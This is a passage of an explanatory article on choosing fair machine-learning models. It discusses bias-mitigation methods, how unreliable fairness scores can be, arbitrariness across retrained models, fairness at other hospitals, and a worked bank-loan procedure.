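- Spectral decoupling penalises very confident answers, on the theory that an overconfident model relies on a few shallow clues.
- Debiased focal loss trains a helper to predict whether the model will get an example right, and penalises the model where success is easy to predict.

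Three more models used rationale extraction, in which one network selects part of the text and another answers from that part alone. The basic version does only this. Another adds an opposing network that tries to answer from the discarded text, which pushes the selector to leave nothing useful there. The third narrows the performance gap between the answering network and one that reads the whole text.

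Brandl and colleagues measured performance by macro-F1, the average of the occupations' F1 scores, in which a rare occupation counts as much as a common one. Their fairness score was the gap in macro-F1 between groups.

To compare the models' reasons with people's, they used 100 biographies in which annotators had marked the words that pointed to the occupation. If the annotators marked $k$ words, the match is the share of those words among the $k$ words to which the model gave most credit:

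$$R@k = \frac{|\text{model's top } k \text{ words} \,\cap\, \text{human's } k \text{ words}|}{k}.$$

They also tried to measure whether the top words explained the answer, by giving only those words to a larger RoBERTa model and checking how well it predicted the occupation. But this measures how informative the words are to a different model, not whether the original model relied on them. The rationale-extraction models can only use the words they select, so their rationales are faithful by design, yet they scored 78.1 to 82.9, below the baseline's 88.5.

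Finally, they tested how much gender information remained inside each model. They froze each model and trained a small classifier to guess a person's gender from the model's internal vectors, using 3,000 biographies from non-medical jobs. High accuracy means the information is there, though the model may not use it.

### A small gap and no male nurses

In a control experiment, Brandl and colleagues changed the training data so that every nurse and psychologist was a woman and every surgeon, dentist and physician was a man, but did not change the test data. Group parity could not help, because there were no male nurses in the training data to repeat.

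| Macro-F1 or F1 | Men | Women | Gap | Male nurses | Female surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45.9 | 34.6 | 11.3 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Group robust optimisation | 53.5 | 60.6 | 7.1 | 0 | 48.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | 45.7 | 47.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 14.8 |
| Spectral decoupling | 48.7 | 50.5 | 1.8 | 0 | 38.7 |
| Gender neutralisation | 81.7 | 82.1 | 0.4 | 61.5 | 69.1 |

Spectral decoupling cut the gap from 11.3 points to 1.8, but the model still didn't recognise a single male nurse. The gap was small because the model did about equally badly for men and women overall. Looking at the words it relied on would have revealed the problem, since "she" and "Mrs" counted towards "nurse" and "he" counted against it. With gender neutralisation, the top words were words like "nurse" and "nursing".

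A team choosing by the gap alone would still have picked gender neutralisation, the best model here. But a team that hadn't tried this method could have chosen spectral decoupling and thought it had nearly solved the problem. Better data also made most of the methods unnecessary. When the researchers balanced men and women within each occupation, the baseline had a gap of 0.8 and an F1 of 76.9 for male nurses.

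### Three criteria, three models

The original biographies make for a harder choice. The table covers the baseline and the five fairness methods.

| | Macro-F1 | Men | Women | Gap | Match with human rationales | Recoverable gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 88.1 | 85.5 | 87.5 | 2.0 | **52.0%** | 93.2% |
| Group parity | 87.8 | 83.8 | 87.5 | 3.7 | 47.8% | 96.6% |
| Gender neutralisation | 87.8 | 82.5 | 86.8 | 4.2 | 48.7% | **65.4%** |
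| Group robust optimisation | 87.6 | 84.2 | 86.4 | 2.2 | 48.8% | 98.2% |
| Spectral decoupling | 87.9 | 85.6 | 86.6 | **1.0** | 49.4% | 96.0% |
| Debiased focal loss | 87.6 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 1.9 | 45.5% | 96.2% |

Spectral decoupling has the smallest gap, the baseline matches human rationales best, and gender neutralisation leaves the least gender information recoverable but has the largest gap. The three models' overall scores are within 0.3 points of each other, so accuracy is little help in choosing between them.

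Much depends on what the model is for. If doctors will check its answers by reading the highlighted words, the baseline's better match is useful. If a recruiter will use it to sort candidates, gender neutralisation has the advantage that changing "he" to "she" can't change the answer, because the method replaces both words before the model reads the text. (Other clues remain, such as membership of a women's organisation. The low figure for recoverable gender may also partly reflect the text, if the researchers neutralised the biographies in that test too.)

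Spectral decoupling halves the baseline's gap between men and women mostly by lowering the women's score, which falls by 0.9 points while the men's rises by 0.1. The case for it is therefore weaker than the smaller gap suggests.

Different criteria also favour different models on the court cases. The baseline had the smallest gap between the two groups, at 0.2 points. Spectral decoupling raised the score for both groups, from 83.1 to 84.2 for Eastern European states and from 83.3 to 87.1 for the others, but widened the gap to 2.9 points. The basic rationale-extraction model matched the reference rationales best, at 57.1% compared with the baseline's 48.8%, but its macro-F1 was 1.7 points lower.

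### Are the criteria independent?

Brandl and colleagues conclude that fair performance and good explanations are independent, and that reducing bias inside a model doesn't necessarily make its performance fairer. The second claim has good support as a warning, because four of the five methods left gender easier to recover than in the baseline, and the one that made it much harder had the largest gap.

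The evidence for the first is thin. The correlation between the worse-served group's score and the match with human rationales, calculated from the published averages, is about 0.5 across the nine biography models and about −0.5 across the eight court models. We would expect opposite signs if there were no general relationship, but with so few models a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be distinguishable from chance. A moderate link in either task could easily have been missed.

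The differences behind these correlations are also small and noisy. Each figure is an average over the three training runs, out of five, that did best on the tuning data. The baseline's gap of 2.0 has a standard deviation of 1.2, so its difference from spectral decoupling may be due to chance. The baseline did better for men by 4.7 points on the tuning data but better for women on the test data. A team that chose the method with the smallest gap on the tuning data would have picked debiased focal loss.

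Misclassifying a few people can produce gaps of this size. If the 1,000 test biographies have the same mix as the training set, about 19 of them describe male nurses. A model that finds 14 of these and wrongly labels three other men as nurses has an F1 of 78% for male nurses. If it misses three more, its F1 falls to 67%. The men's macro-F1 is the average over five occupations, so those three errors lower it by about 2 points, roughly the difference between the baseline's gap and the gap with gender neutralisation.

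(The reported gaps don't always equal the difference between the group scores. For gender neutralisation this is only rounding. For group parity on the court cases, the scores differ by 1.7 points, but the paper gives a gap of 2.5 in one table and 2.7 in another.)

The study therefore shows that fairness and behaviour can favour different models, but not how often they do. It also examined small language models that predate current chatbots. Later work on combining the criteria has mostly used tables of data about loans, income and crime.

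### Training for a fair process or for fair outcomes

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Procedural Fairness and Its Relationship with Distributive Fairness in Machine Learning*, compared the two aims directly. They paired each person in the training data with the most similar person from the other group, and penalised a small neural network for explaining the pair's predictions differently:

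$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction error} + \alpha \times \text{average difference between the pair's explanations}.$$

On average over seven datasets, this raised the p-value of their process-fairness test from 0.158 to 0.917. It also narrowed the gap in selection rates from 19.1 to 12.2 points and lowered accuracy from 84.4% to 83.5%. On COMPAS, however, the selection gap grew from 23.9 to 26.1 points. The researchers used a fast attribution method in training and SHAP in the test, which makes it less likely that the networks had learned to satisfy only one measure.

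They then used three standard methods to train for equal selection rates instead. The selection gap shrank, but the process still failed the test. The new networks failed on COMPAS and a dataset of law students, where ordinary networks had passed. According to the attributions, this was because the new networks used the protected attribute in favour of the disadvantaged group on all seven datasets. The ordinary networks had used it in favour of the advantaged group on five, and had shown no clear preference on COMPAS and the law-student dataset.

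In a simpler experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a logistic regression model and set its weight on the protected attribute by hand. With a weight of zero, the model applied the same rule to everybody, but the selection gap remained because the recorded outcomes differed between groups. As they moved the weight in favour of the disadvantaged group, the gap shrank to zero and then reversed. When the groups were selected equally, the advantage that the weight gave the disadvantaged group offset the other group's advantage in the data.

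Whether this is a fault depends on why the recorded outcomes differ. In the loan example, the bank's records missed some repayments, so some applicants in group B who had a 60% chance of repaying appeared to have a 40% chance. Adding 20 points to their scores would treat them like equally good borrowers in group A. An explanation test would flag this adjustment as unfair, even though its purpose is to correct the error in the records. If the records were right, the same bonus would put applicants from group B ahead of people in group A who were just as likely to repay. Some people would still defend that as a way to share out opportunities, but they couldn't justify it as a correction to the records.

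Neither kind of training can distinguish these cases. Wang and colleagues call a dataset biased when positive outcomes are more common in one group, but this alone doesn't show that the records are wrong. In their synthetic data, for example, one group simply has more positive outcomes, and a perfectly accurate model would reproduce the difference. A bonus for the whole group is also an imprecise correction, because it helps people with accurate records as much as people with inaccurate ones.

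Wang and colleagues prefer to remove the bias from the data first and then train for a fair process. In their experiments, this reduced the selection gap to 5.3 points or less on every dataset. They repaired the real datasets by converting each person's record into a new form that hid the person's group. But a repair like this is still an adjustment based on group, made before training instead of during it. Explanations based on the converted records would not show this adjustment. A team would still have to justify it, and could make mistakes whether it adjusts before training or during it.

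### Optimising all three at once

Since 2025, researchers have tried training models for accuracy, fair outcomes and a fair process together. The survey by Popoola and Sheppard describes one such method, by Germino and colleagues. Its loss adds terms for F1, the selection gap, and how much the explanation of the model's prediction for a person changes when their recorded group changes. Germino and colleagues tested it on nine datasets with many weightings of the three aims. It gave the best trade-off in 59% of cases, nearly 3.5 times as often as the next best method.

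The group-explanation method by Popoola and Sheppard, which compares each person with the average member of both groups, also leaves a choice between a smaller gap in outcomes and a smaller difference in explanations. On the Adult census data, a standard method that trains only for fair outcomes had an equalised-odds gap of 0.061, an explanation difference of 0.245 and an F1 of 0.627. The three-part method had a wider gap (0.141) but a much smaller explanation difference (0.054) and a higher F1 (0.676). On COMPAS, adding only the outcome term raised the explanation difference from 0.030 to 0.034. Adding only the process term lowered it to 0.028, and adding both lowered it to 0.023.

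Popoola and Sheppard (2026) propose a newer method in *Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* It matches each person with someone from the other group who has the same true outcome and similar finances, and penalises differences between the explanations for their predictions as well as unequal error rates. The explanation difference ranges from 0 (identical) to 1 (opposite). Popoola and Sheppard call it "hidden bias" when the two people get the same prediction but noticeably different explanations.

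| | German Credit, ordinary | German Credit, three-part | Adult, ordinary | Adult, three-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.826 | 0.815 | 0.678 | 0.656 |
| Chance of ranking a positive case above a negative one | 0.735 | 0.693 | 0.907 | 0.876 |
| Equalised-odds gap | 0.210 | 0.018 | 0.124 | 0.062 |
| Explanation difference | 0.559 | 0.208 | 0.478 | 0.083 |
| Share of people with "hidden bias" | 67.9% | 17.1% | 67.8% | 1.0% |

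On American mortgage records from 2024, the method lowered the explanation difference to 0.26, compared with 0.36 to 0.40 for the other methods. On the German Credit dataset, about 90% of people fell into the "hidden bias" category under three methods that aimed only at fair outcomes, a much higher share than under ordinary training.

These shares almost certainly exaggerate how much unfair reasoning there is. Suppose a model gives savings and length of employment the same weight for everyone. A man is two units above the reference case on savings and one unit above it on employment, and a woman is one unit above on savings and two on employment. Both get three points. The method compares only the direction of their explanations, so the difference is

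$$\frac{1}{2}\left\lVert \frac{(2,1)}{\sqrt{5}} - \frac{(1,2)}{\sqrt{5}} \right\rVert \approx 0.32,$$

even though the model treats them in exactly the same way. Such pairs can easily arise on German Credit, where the matching ignored both of these features. The researchers acknowledge that differences between the matched people affect the score. Their synthetic data suggest that the effect is large. The true outcomes there depended only on financial features unrelated to group, yet most of the comparison methods still put between 39% and 99% of people in the "hidden bias" category.

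The two methods also conflict on what to measure. The earlier method penalises a model for relying on features whose averages differ between the groups. In the newer paper, the effect of those differences counts as a distortion, because it reflects how the groups differ rather than how the model treats them. A team that adds "process fairness" as a third objective therefore has to decide which version to use.

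Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *GESD*, left the loss alone and added behaviour to the search for a model. Their behaviour score is the difference between groups in how much explanations change when the input changes slightly. They varied a neural network's learning rate, training time and cut-off, then picked a model from the trade-off curve by minimising

$$T = \max_i \; w_i\,|f_i - z_i^*|,$$

where $f_i$ is a model's score on objective $i$, $z_i^*$ is the ideal score and $w_i$ is the weight. The weights were 0.4 for predictive performance and 0.3 each for the selection gap and the behaviour score. This rule looks only at a model's largest weighted shortfall, so it avoids models that do very badly on any one objective.

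The search did well on German Credit, but on data about students' maths results, a plain logistic regression trained on reweighted data did better on all three objectives. Its ranking score was 0.93 compared with 0.91 for the search, its selection gap was 0.04 compared with 0.16, and its difference in explanation stability was 0.002 compared with 0.004. Adding a third objective doesn't help much if the search leaves out the best type of model.

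(The study also corrects the survey's comparison of SHAP alone with SHAP averaged with LIME, in which the two p-values came from different models. For the neural network, the p-values were 0.25 and 0.002, and for the logistic regression 0.96 and 0.27.)

### A pass-or-fail test or a third objective?

A team can use a behaviour score to reject models before comparing the rest, or it can weigh the score against accuracy and fairness. For the biography models, the two methods can lead to different choices. If a team rejects every model with recoverable gender above 70%, only gender neutralisation is left. A team could instead rescale macro-F1, the gap and recoverable gender from 0 for the worst of the six models to 1 for the best, then add the three scores. The baseline then wins with 1.84, ahead of spectral decoupling with 1.67 and gender neutralisation with 1.40. If macro-F1 and the gap have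 equal weights, gender neutralisation wins only when recoverable gender gets more than 43% of the total weight.

A pass-or-fail test suits behaviour that no gain in accuracy could justify, such as rejecting a woman whom the model would have accepted if she were a man. With a weighted score, a model could do this more often and make up for it with slightly higher accuracy. But several tests together may rule out every model. If the team also required a gap of at most 2 points and at least a 50% match with human rationales, all six models would fail.

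A third objective works better than a pass/fail cutoff for differences of degree. It is hard to justify passing a model with an explanation difference of 0.21 and failing one with 0.26, but a team could reasonably prefer the lower figure between two otherwise similar models. However, training on a measure can improve the score without improving the behaviour. Researchers have, for example, trained unfair models to show almost no attribution for the protected attribute. A team that trains on one measure should therefore test the result with another, preferably one based on the model's decisions.

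Explanation scores are also more useful for deciding what to investigate than as pass-or-fail tests. Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations produced after training can't certify a fair process. If they are right, a pass proves little. A failure may only mean that the matched people were different.

A group-swap test on realistic borderline cases is a better candidate, because it measures the decisions themselves. A model that adds points for one group to make up for biased records would still fail, so before setting the test, the team has to decide whether it wants such a correction.

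## How reliable are the fairness scores behind the choice?

Every rule for choosing a model relies on scores from a limited number of people, and a different sample would have given different scores. Suppose a hiring model passes 80% of the good candidates in both groups. If a team tests it on $n_a$ good candidates from one group and $n_b$ from the other, the 95% interval on the gap in true positive rates extends about

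$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n_a} + \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{n_b}}$$

either side of the measured gap. With 100 good candidates per group, that is 11 percentage points. About one time in six, the team would measure a gap of 8 points or more in a perfectly even-handed model.

Narrowing the margin of error to 5 points takes about 490 good candidates per group. Adding data only for the larger group hardly helps, since the margin is still about 8 points with 100 good candidates in one group and 10,000 in the other. A true positive rate is calculated only from people who actually have the outcome, so if a disease affects 5% of patients, finding 490 cases per group means testing about 9,800 patients in each.

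Noise also makes the min-max gap grow with the number of groups, an effect that *AgentFairBench* initially misinterpreted. If six groups each had 100 positive cases and an underlying true positive rate of 80%, the measured gap would average about 10 points. A single even-handed model therefore tends to look less fair than it is.

Choosing between many models has the opposite effect. Suppose 20 candidate models all have a true gap of 10 points, and the team tests each on its own sample of 100 good candidates per group. There is a 72% chance that at least one model will show a gap below 2 points. If the team picks that model, its average gap on new people will still be 10 points. (Teams usually test all their candidates on the same people, so the models share some of the luck and the effect is weaker.)

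The remedy is to choose the model using data from one set of people and measure its fairness on data from another. The second set gives an unbiased estimate only once, because a team that dislikes the result and goes back for a different model is then using the second set to choose as well.

### Retraining the same model

Chance also affects training. A random seed is a number that fixes a program's random choices, such as the order of the training examples. Forde and colleagues trained CheXNet, a network that detects diseases in chest X-rays, 50 times with the same data, settings and starting weights, changing only the order of the images.

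The 50 versions were almost equally good overall. For any one disease, the chance of ranking a random positive case above a random negative one varied by at most 2.3 points. But for one disease, the gap in true positive rates between men and women varied by up to 22.6 points.

That figure is the most extreme result across several diseases, and small samples probably contribute to it. The researchers included diseases with just over 50 test cases per sex, so a single patient could move a rate by almost 2 percentage points. They also set a separate cut-off for each version, which adds variation. With thousands of cases, the gaps would probably vary less.

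Even so, all 50 versions were tested on the same patients, so their scores differed because they made different predictions for those patients. Some versions may be fairer than others, and a team could reasonably retrain a model several times and keep the fairest version. A second test set would show whether that version really is fairer. Because retraining alone can change a model's fairness score, comparing two fairness methods on one training run each is weak evidence about which method is better.

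The gap can also change during a single training run. *Individual Arbitrariness and Group Fairness* (Long, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) describes work by Ganesh and colleagues in which fairness scores varied widely from one pass through the training data to the next. Ganesh and colleagues attribute this to unstable predictions for minority groups.

### Aiming below the limit

*The Role of Uncertainty in Assessing the Fairness of Machine Learning Models* proposes a procedure for estimating how much a model's fairness could vary. It uses the bootstrap, which imitates collecting new data by drawing records at random from the existing data. Each record goes back after it is drawn, so some appear several times and others not at all. The procedure has two levels:

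1. Draw a resampled version of the whole data set, and split it into a training part and a validation part.
2. Resample the training part, and train a model on it with the required level of fairness.
3. Measure the model's unfairness and accuracy on the validation part.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, then go back to step 1.

In their simulations, the researchers used 100 rounds of the outer loop and 20 or 50 of the inner one, which means training 2,000 or 5,000 models for each setting. The result is a spread of fairness and accuracy scores. To compare settings, they suggest a pinball loss, their softer alternative to a fairness floor. If $u$ is the measured unfairness and $r$ the required level,

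$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} q\,(u - r) & \text{if } u > r \\ (1-q)\,(r-u) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $q = 0.9$, exceeding the required level by one point costs nine times as much as staying one point below it.

They applied the bootstrap to COMPAS and to data on law students. Their measure of unfairness was roughly the share of a model's predictive power that comes from race, sex and age. The results centred near the target, but some models were less fair than required. A team that must stay below a limit therefore has to set its target below that limit. If the limit is 0.10 and the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.02, a target of 0.067 keeps about 95% of models within the limit. On COMPAS the spread was so wide that models with targets of 0.2 and 0.5 were hard to tell apart.

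The bootstrap shows whether a way of building models usually gives fair results, not whether one finished model is fair. It also can't correct for a sample that misrepresents the population. Because the procedure resamples before it splits the data, copies of the same person's record can end up in both the training and test data. This matters little for the simple regressions in the paper, but it would make a model that memorises its training data look better than it is.

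### One model, 28 fairness scores

Even when a model and its predictions are fixed, its fairness score depends on how it is evaluated. In *One Model Many Scores*, Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) used American census data to train 61,440 models that predict whether people on low incomes have public health insurance. They scored each model in 28 ways by varying which groups they compared (White people and everyone else, or nine racial groups separately), whether they kept the smallest groups, and whether they used all the test data or one of six subsets, such as the people in one city. The score was always the larger of the gaps between groups in true and false positive rates, where 0 is perfectly fair and 1 is as unfair as possible.

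For 94.5% of the models, the highest and lowest of the 28 scores were at least 0.9 apart. For 5.8%, the lowest score was 0 and the highest was 1.

The results for one model, which the researchers picked because its scores varied by a typical amount, suggest why. The model scored 0.64 when the test included everyone, split into nine groups. Comparing White people with everyone else lowered the score to 0.02. Keeping the groups separate but dropping the smallest two, which contained about 0.3% of people, roughly halved the original score.

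Tiny groups therefore seem to cause much of the variation. If only three people in a group have insurance, the measured true positive rate can only be 0, 33%, 67% or 100%, and a chance result in one such group is enough to push the gap towards 1. Simson and colleagues were surprised that, of the nine design choices they varied when building the models, how they split the data into training and test sets influenced fairness the most. Tiny groups would also explain this, because the split determines which few of their members are in the test set.

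The reassuring score of 0.02 is no more reliable than the 0.64. Combining all the minority groups can hide serious unfairness to one of them, especially a small one. Publishing each group's rate with its margin of error would show which gaps are large and which are only uncertain.

A company could calculate all 28 scores and publish the best one without making a false statement. Simson and colleagues call this "fairness hacking", after p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They recommend publishing the whole range of scores. They report a single case study, and it includes practices they condemn, such as leaving out small groups, so scores in a typical honest evaluation would have less room to vary.

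Fixing the test in advance also limits selective reporting, but the practice seems rare in at least one field. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026) reviewed 78 studies of AI for fetal ultrasound. Eleven reported a fairness audit, and none had set a fairness threshold beforehand.

### Same scores, different people

Models from the set of near-equally accurate models can also have the same fairness score and still disagree about individuals. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measured how often this happens. They trained 101 models on different resamples of the same data and asked how likely two of them were to give a person the same answer. If $B_1$ of the $B$ models say yes and $B_0$ say no, this self-consistency is

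$$1 - \frac{2B_0B_1}{B(B-1)}.$$

It is 1 when all the models agree and about 0.5 when they split evenly. A value of at least 0.75 requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree.

On COMPAS, about half the defendants had a self-consistency below 0.7 with one common type of model. For nearly a quarter it was about 0.5, so the prediction depended almost entirely on which resample the model was trained on. White and non-white defendants had fairly close error rates and almost equal arbitrariness, so comparing the groups would not have revealed the arbitrariness. On the Adult census data, most predictions were much more stable, but those for men were less stable than those for women.

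Training a model to be fairer can make its predictions depend more on the random seed. In one experiment, Long and colleagues predicted students' performance with models that differed only in their seed. The ordinary models mostly agreed. After they applied a fairness method, the gaps between groups shrank and accuracy fell slightly, but for 20% of the students the prediction became about as unpredictable as a coin flip.

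Adding a fairness requirement can increase the number of acceptable models, as an invented example shows. A bank's models all approve the same 60 people in group A and 50 in group B, and a fairness method has to reject ten more people in A. If 20 of the approved applicants in A are equally close to the cut-off, there are 184,756 ways to choose the ten, all with the same gap between the groups and the same expected accuracy. Those 20 people were all sure of a loan before the change, but now each has a 50% chance, depending on the random seed.

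The choice of fairness method also affects whose outcomes change. In *When mitigating bias is unfair*, Krco, Laugel and colleagues (2023) adjusted several methods to reach similar accuracy and fairness on five data sets. Of the people whose outcome was changed by at least one method, fewer than 9% had it changed by every method.

They also ran each method ten times. On Adult, one method changed the outcome for 11.6% of people in an average run, and 4.2% of people got a changed outcome in all ten runs. For another method, the figures were 18.9% and 0.06%. Requiring a changed outcome in all ten runs is a harsh test. The first method's figures are what we would expect if each affected person had about a 90% chance of a changed outcome in any run. For the second method, that chance is only about 53%.

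Krco and colleagues suggest that teams compare whose outcomes each method changes and in which direction, which would also reveal levelling down.

It is debatable whether arbitrariness is unfair in itself. Any cut-off separates people who are almost identical, and a single model at least gives the same answer to everyone with the same record. Even when 101 models all agree, they can be wrong. The objection to arbitrariness is strongest when a decision has serious consequences and the only reason for it is a random number. It is also stronger if many employers use the same model, because the same unlucky people would then be rejected every time.

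### Averaging models and abstaining

Cooper and colleagues propose letting the 101 models vote and giving no answer when self-consistency is below 0.75. They also tried a version in which each of the 101 voters combines many models. These voters agree more, so the system abstains less. In the table, the errors and gaps for the two voting systems cover only the people who got an answer.

| | Average single model | Vote with abstention | Vote among combined models |
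|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: error | 17% | 8% | 14% |
| Adult: false negative gap, women and men | 6.3 points | 4.1 points | 5.8 points |
| New York mortgages: false negative gap, Hispanic and other applicants | 0.7 points | 1.1 points | 2.2 points |
| COMPAS: false positive gap, white and non-white defendants | 2.1 points | 3.0 points | 1.8 points |

The fall in error on Adult from 17% to 8% is not a fair comparison, because the vote leaves out the hardest cases, where the error was close to 40%. Someone still has to decide those cases, and for the COMPAS models with so many unstable predictions, they would include almost half the defendants. If a system abstains more often for one group, that group depends more on whoever decides the remaining cases. Cooper and colleagues found that the system abstained more often for men on Adult, but they rarely found such a difference between groups elsewhere.

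They conclude that most of the unfairness in standard test data disappears once researchers account for arbitrariness. Their table supports only the narrower claim that the average gap was already small on some of these data sets and that results from a few single models can mislead. Voting sometimes widened the gap, and averaging can't remove a gap that all the models share. When Wang and colleagues averaged ten runs on COMPAS, they still found an equalised-odds gap of about 15 points in networks with no information about race. The two studies may disagree because they used different features and divided the defendants differently.

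Long and colleagues average the scores of several models after applying a fairness method to each. They prove that the chance of two such averages giving a person different decisions falls exponentially as the number of models in each average grows. Someone whose average score is almost exactly at the cut-off can still get either decision. Averaging leaves accuracy and group fairness roughly unchanged.

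Sokol, Kull and colleagues (2022), in *Cross-model Fairness*, consider a more generous rule, under which each person gets the most favourable decision that any of the equally accurate models would give. They compare it to the presumption of innocence. The rule can lead to many more wrong approvals. If each of ten models wrongly approves 10% of bad borrowers, and they make these mistakes independently, about 65% of bad borrowers will be approved by at least one model. Real models share many mistakes, so the true figure would be lower, but Sokol and colleagues still found that accuracy fell, particularly with flexible types of model. They suggest limiting the choice to models that suit the problem, which leaves fewer conflicting answers.

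### Does fairness carry over to another hospital?

Averaging and larger tests reduce the effects of chance on fairness scores, but the scores still only describe fairness for people like those in the data. In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained 3,456 models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital and tested them on X-rays from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam. They measured fairness by underdiagnosis, or how often a model misses disease in each group.

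Models that were more accurate in Boston were also more accurate elsewhere, but fairness was less predictable. In five of the 16 combinations of diagnosis and protected attribute studied, models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was positive but weak. The correlation was highest, at 0.98, for fluid around the lungs compared by age. For collapsed lungs compared by sex and race together, it was −0.50.

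Another model, trained in California, shows how a gap can open up. At home, it wrongly called ill men and ill women healthy at almost the same rate. In Boston this error rate rose by 3.9 points for women and 0.8 points for men, and the gap became 3.2 points. In general,

$$\text{new gap} = \text{old gap} + \text{change for women} - \text{change for men},$$

so a gap of zero at home is no protection if the move affects one group more.

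Yang and colleagues also tested rules for choosing a model using only data from the home hospital. After dropping models with poor accuracy, they measured how well a simple classifier could guess a patient's age, sex or race from each model's internal features, much as Brandl and colleagues tested text models for gender. Across 42 combinations of hospital data, diagnosis and attribute, the models whose features made the attribute hardest to guess had smaller gaps at other hospitals, on average, than the models with the smallest gap at the home hospital. This may partly be the selection effect again, because the smallest of many measured gaps is probably due to some luck that wouldn't carry over to other hospitals.

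The advantage is less certain than the published p-value of about $10^{-93}$ suggests. With 42 results for each rule, the test could not give a value below about $10^{-24}$, so it was presumably run on the 1,000 bootstrap resamples. Adding more resamples can make almost any difference look more significant. The 42 combinations also share models and hospitals, so they are not independent.

Follow-up studies disagree about how much this hidden information matters. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, studied large pretrained models on the same Boston data. Sex was very easy to recover from the models' features, but removing it reduced diagnostic performance by less than 0.001 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. Heart failure was harder to recover, but removing it reduced performance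 by 0.018. Removing race and related heart conditions did not narrow the gap between racial groups.

In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari (2026) removed sex, race and age together from similar models on the California data, and the gaps in underdiagnosis between age groups shrank. *Representation Disentanglement for Fair Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (2026) also reports fairer results on four diagnostic tasks after training a model to depend less on demographic information.

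The studies measured fairness differently, which may explain part of the conflict. Kim and colleagues compared how well the models ranked patients within each group, while Yang and colleagues and Askari and Golnari measured gaps in error rates. If a model adds the same number of points to every woman's score, it ranks women exactly as before, but a different number of them cross the cut-off. Removing those points would narrow a gap in error rates without changing the ranking. Kim and colleagues also didn't fully remove the information about sex and race, since a more flexible classifier could still recover both almost as well as before.

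None of these three newer studies tested whether removing the information helps at a different hospital, so Yang and colleagues' finding about transfer still needs an independent check. Another way to prepare a model for new settings is to add computer-generated images of underrepresented groups and conditions to the training data, as Ktena, Wiles and colleagues (2024) did in *Generative models improve fairness of medical classifiers under distribution shifts*. With any of these methods, the model still needs to be tested on patients from the new site, and many developers never do this. In the review of fetal ultrasound, only 27 of the 78 studies used data from a centre that did not contribute to training, and accuracy there was typically about 6 points lower.

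## What should a team do, and what does the law require?

A team that knows its fairness scores are uncertain still has to pick a model. This procedure settles as much as possible before anyone has results to defend:

1. Name the harm and the people it could affect.
2. Check what the recorded outcome really measures.
3. Fix the measures and limits before seeing any results.
4. Train candidates of several types.
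5. Discard those that fall below a minimum for any group.
6. Test how the others behave.
7. Choose by the rule fixed in step 3.
8. Confirm the choice on fresh data.
9. Record the reasons.
10. Monitor the model in use.

The steps draw on several guides, which sometimes disagree. In the running example, which is invented, a bank wants to replace its scorecard for personal loans. Its test data cover 8,000 applicants from group A, of whom 80% would repay, and 2,000 from group B, of whom 75% would.

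### Before training a model

The bank can harm applicants by refusing people who would have repaid, or by lending to people who then default and end up worse off. If it looked only at approvals, it would miss the second harm. The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, likewise puts mapping a system's context and possible harms before measuring them.

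Knowing which groups to check is harder. *A Review of Fairness and a Practical Guide to Selecting Context-Appropriate Fairness* (Barr, Erdelyi and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of bias studies in which only one study had looked for badly treated groups without choosing them in advance. That study found a group nobody had thought to test, which its author later described as "workers". Combinations of characteristics matter too. Popoola and Sheppard describe a 2018 audit of commercial face recognition systems, which made more mistakes about women with darker skin than about men with lighter skin. The difference in error rates was as large as 34 percentage points. The bank therefore lists every combination of ethnicity, sex and age band that has enough people to measure.

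The bank next considers the label, which is whether an applicant repaid. It knows this only for the people it lent to, so it buys credit records that show how refused applicants repaid other lenders. These records are imperfect, because other lenders offered different terms and some refused applicants never borrowed elsewhere.

The guide by Barr and colleagues includes a flowchart for choosing a fairness measure. If the data are biased, it recommends comparing groups rather than similar individuals, because group measures check predictions against real outcomes. But this helps only if the recorded outcomes are sound, and Barr and colleagues acknowledge that the guide's measures can miss bias in the data. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for reporting clinical prediction models, includes a more useful instruction to describe known health inequalities between groups. Following it might have led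 the hospital algorithm's developers to reconsider using cost as a proxy for illness.

The third step is to choose the measures. The flowchart uses twelve criteria, including whether the law requires equal selection, whether the cut-off will change over time, whether base rates are equal, and whether false positives or false negatives are worse. If false negatives are worse, for example, it suggests comparing true positive rates.

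A team should first write down which answer counts as "positive". Barr and colleagues advise emphasising the true positive rate when predicting loan repayment, because mistakes are costly. That makes sense if "positive" means default, since a missed defaulter costs the lender money. If it means repayment, the costly mistake is a false positive, so precision matters more to the lender.

The flowchart also steers teams away from error rates and towards score-based measures when base rates differ. But an error-rate gap still describes what happened to people, so Barr and colleagues overstate the case when they say it is now widely accepted that equalised odds was the wrong test for COMPAS. Using scores doesn't avoid the conflict between fairness measures, because the theorem by Kleinberg and colleagues applies to scores too.

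The bank decides to compare true positive rates anyway, but it sets a minimum instead of requiring equality. Before training anything, it writes down these rules:

- The model must approve at least 75% of good borrowers in each group.
- No more than 14% of the loans in either group may default.
- Accuracy must be within 1.5 points of the most accurate candidate.
- Changing a name may change at most 1% of borderline decisions.
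- Of the models that pass, the bank will take the one that approves the most good borrowers in whichever group it serves worse.

Each number is a judgement open to dispute, but writing the numbers down first at least stops the bank from adjusting them to fit a favourite model.

### Finding candidates and rejecting them

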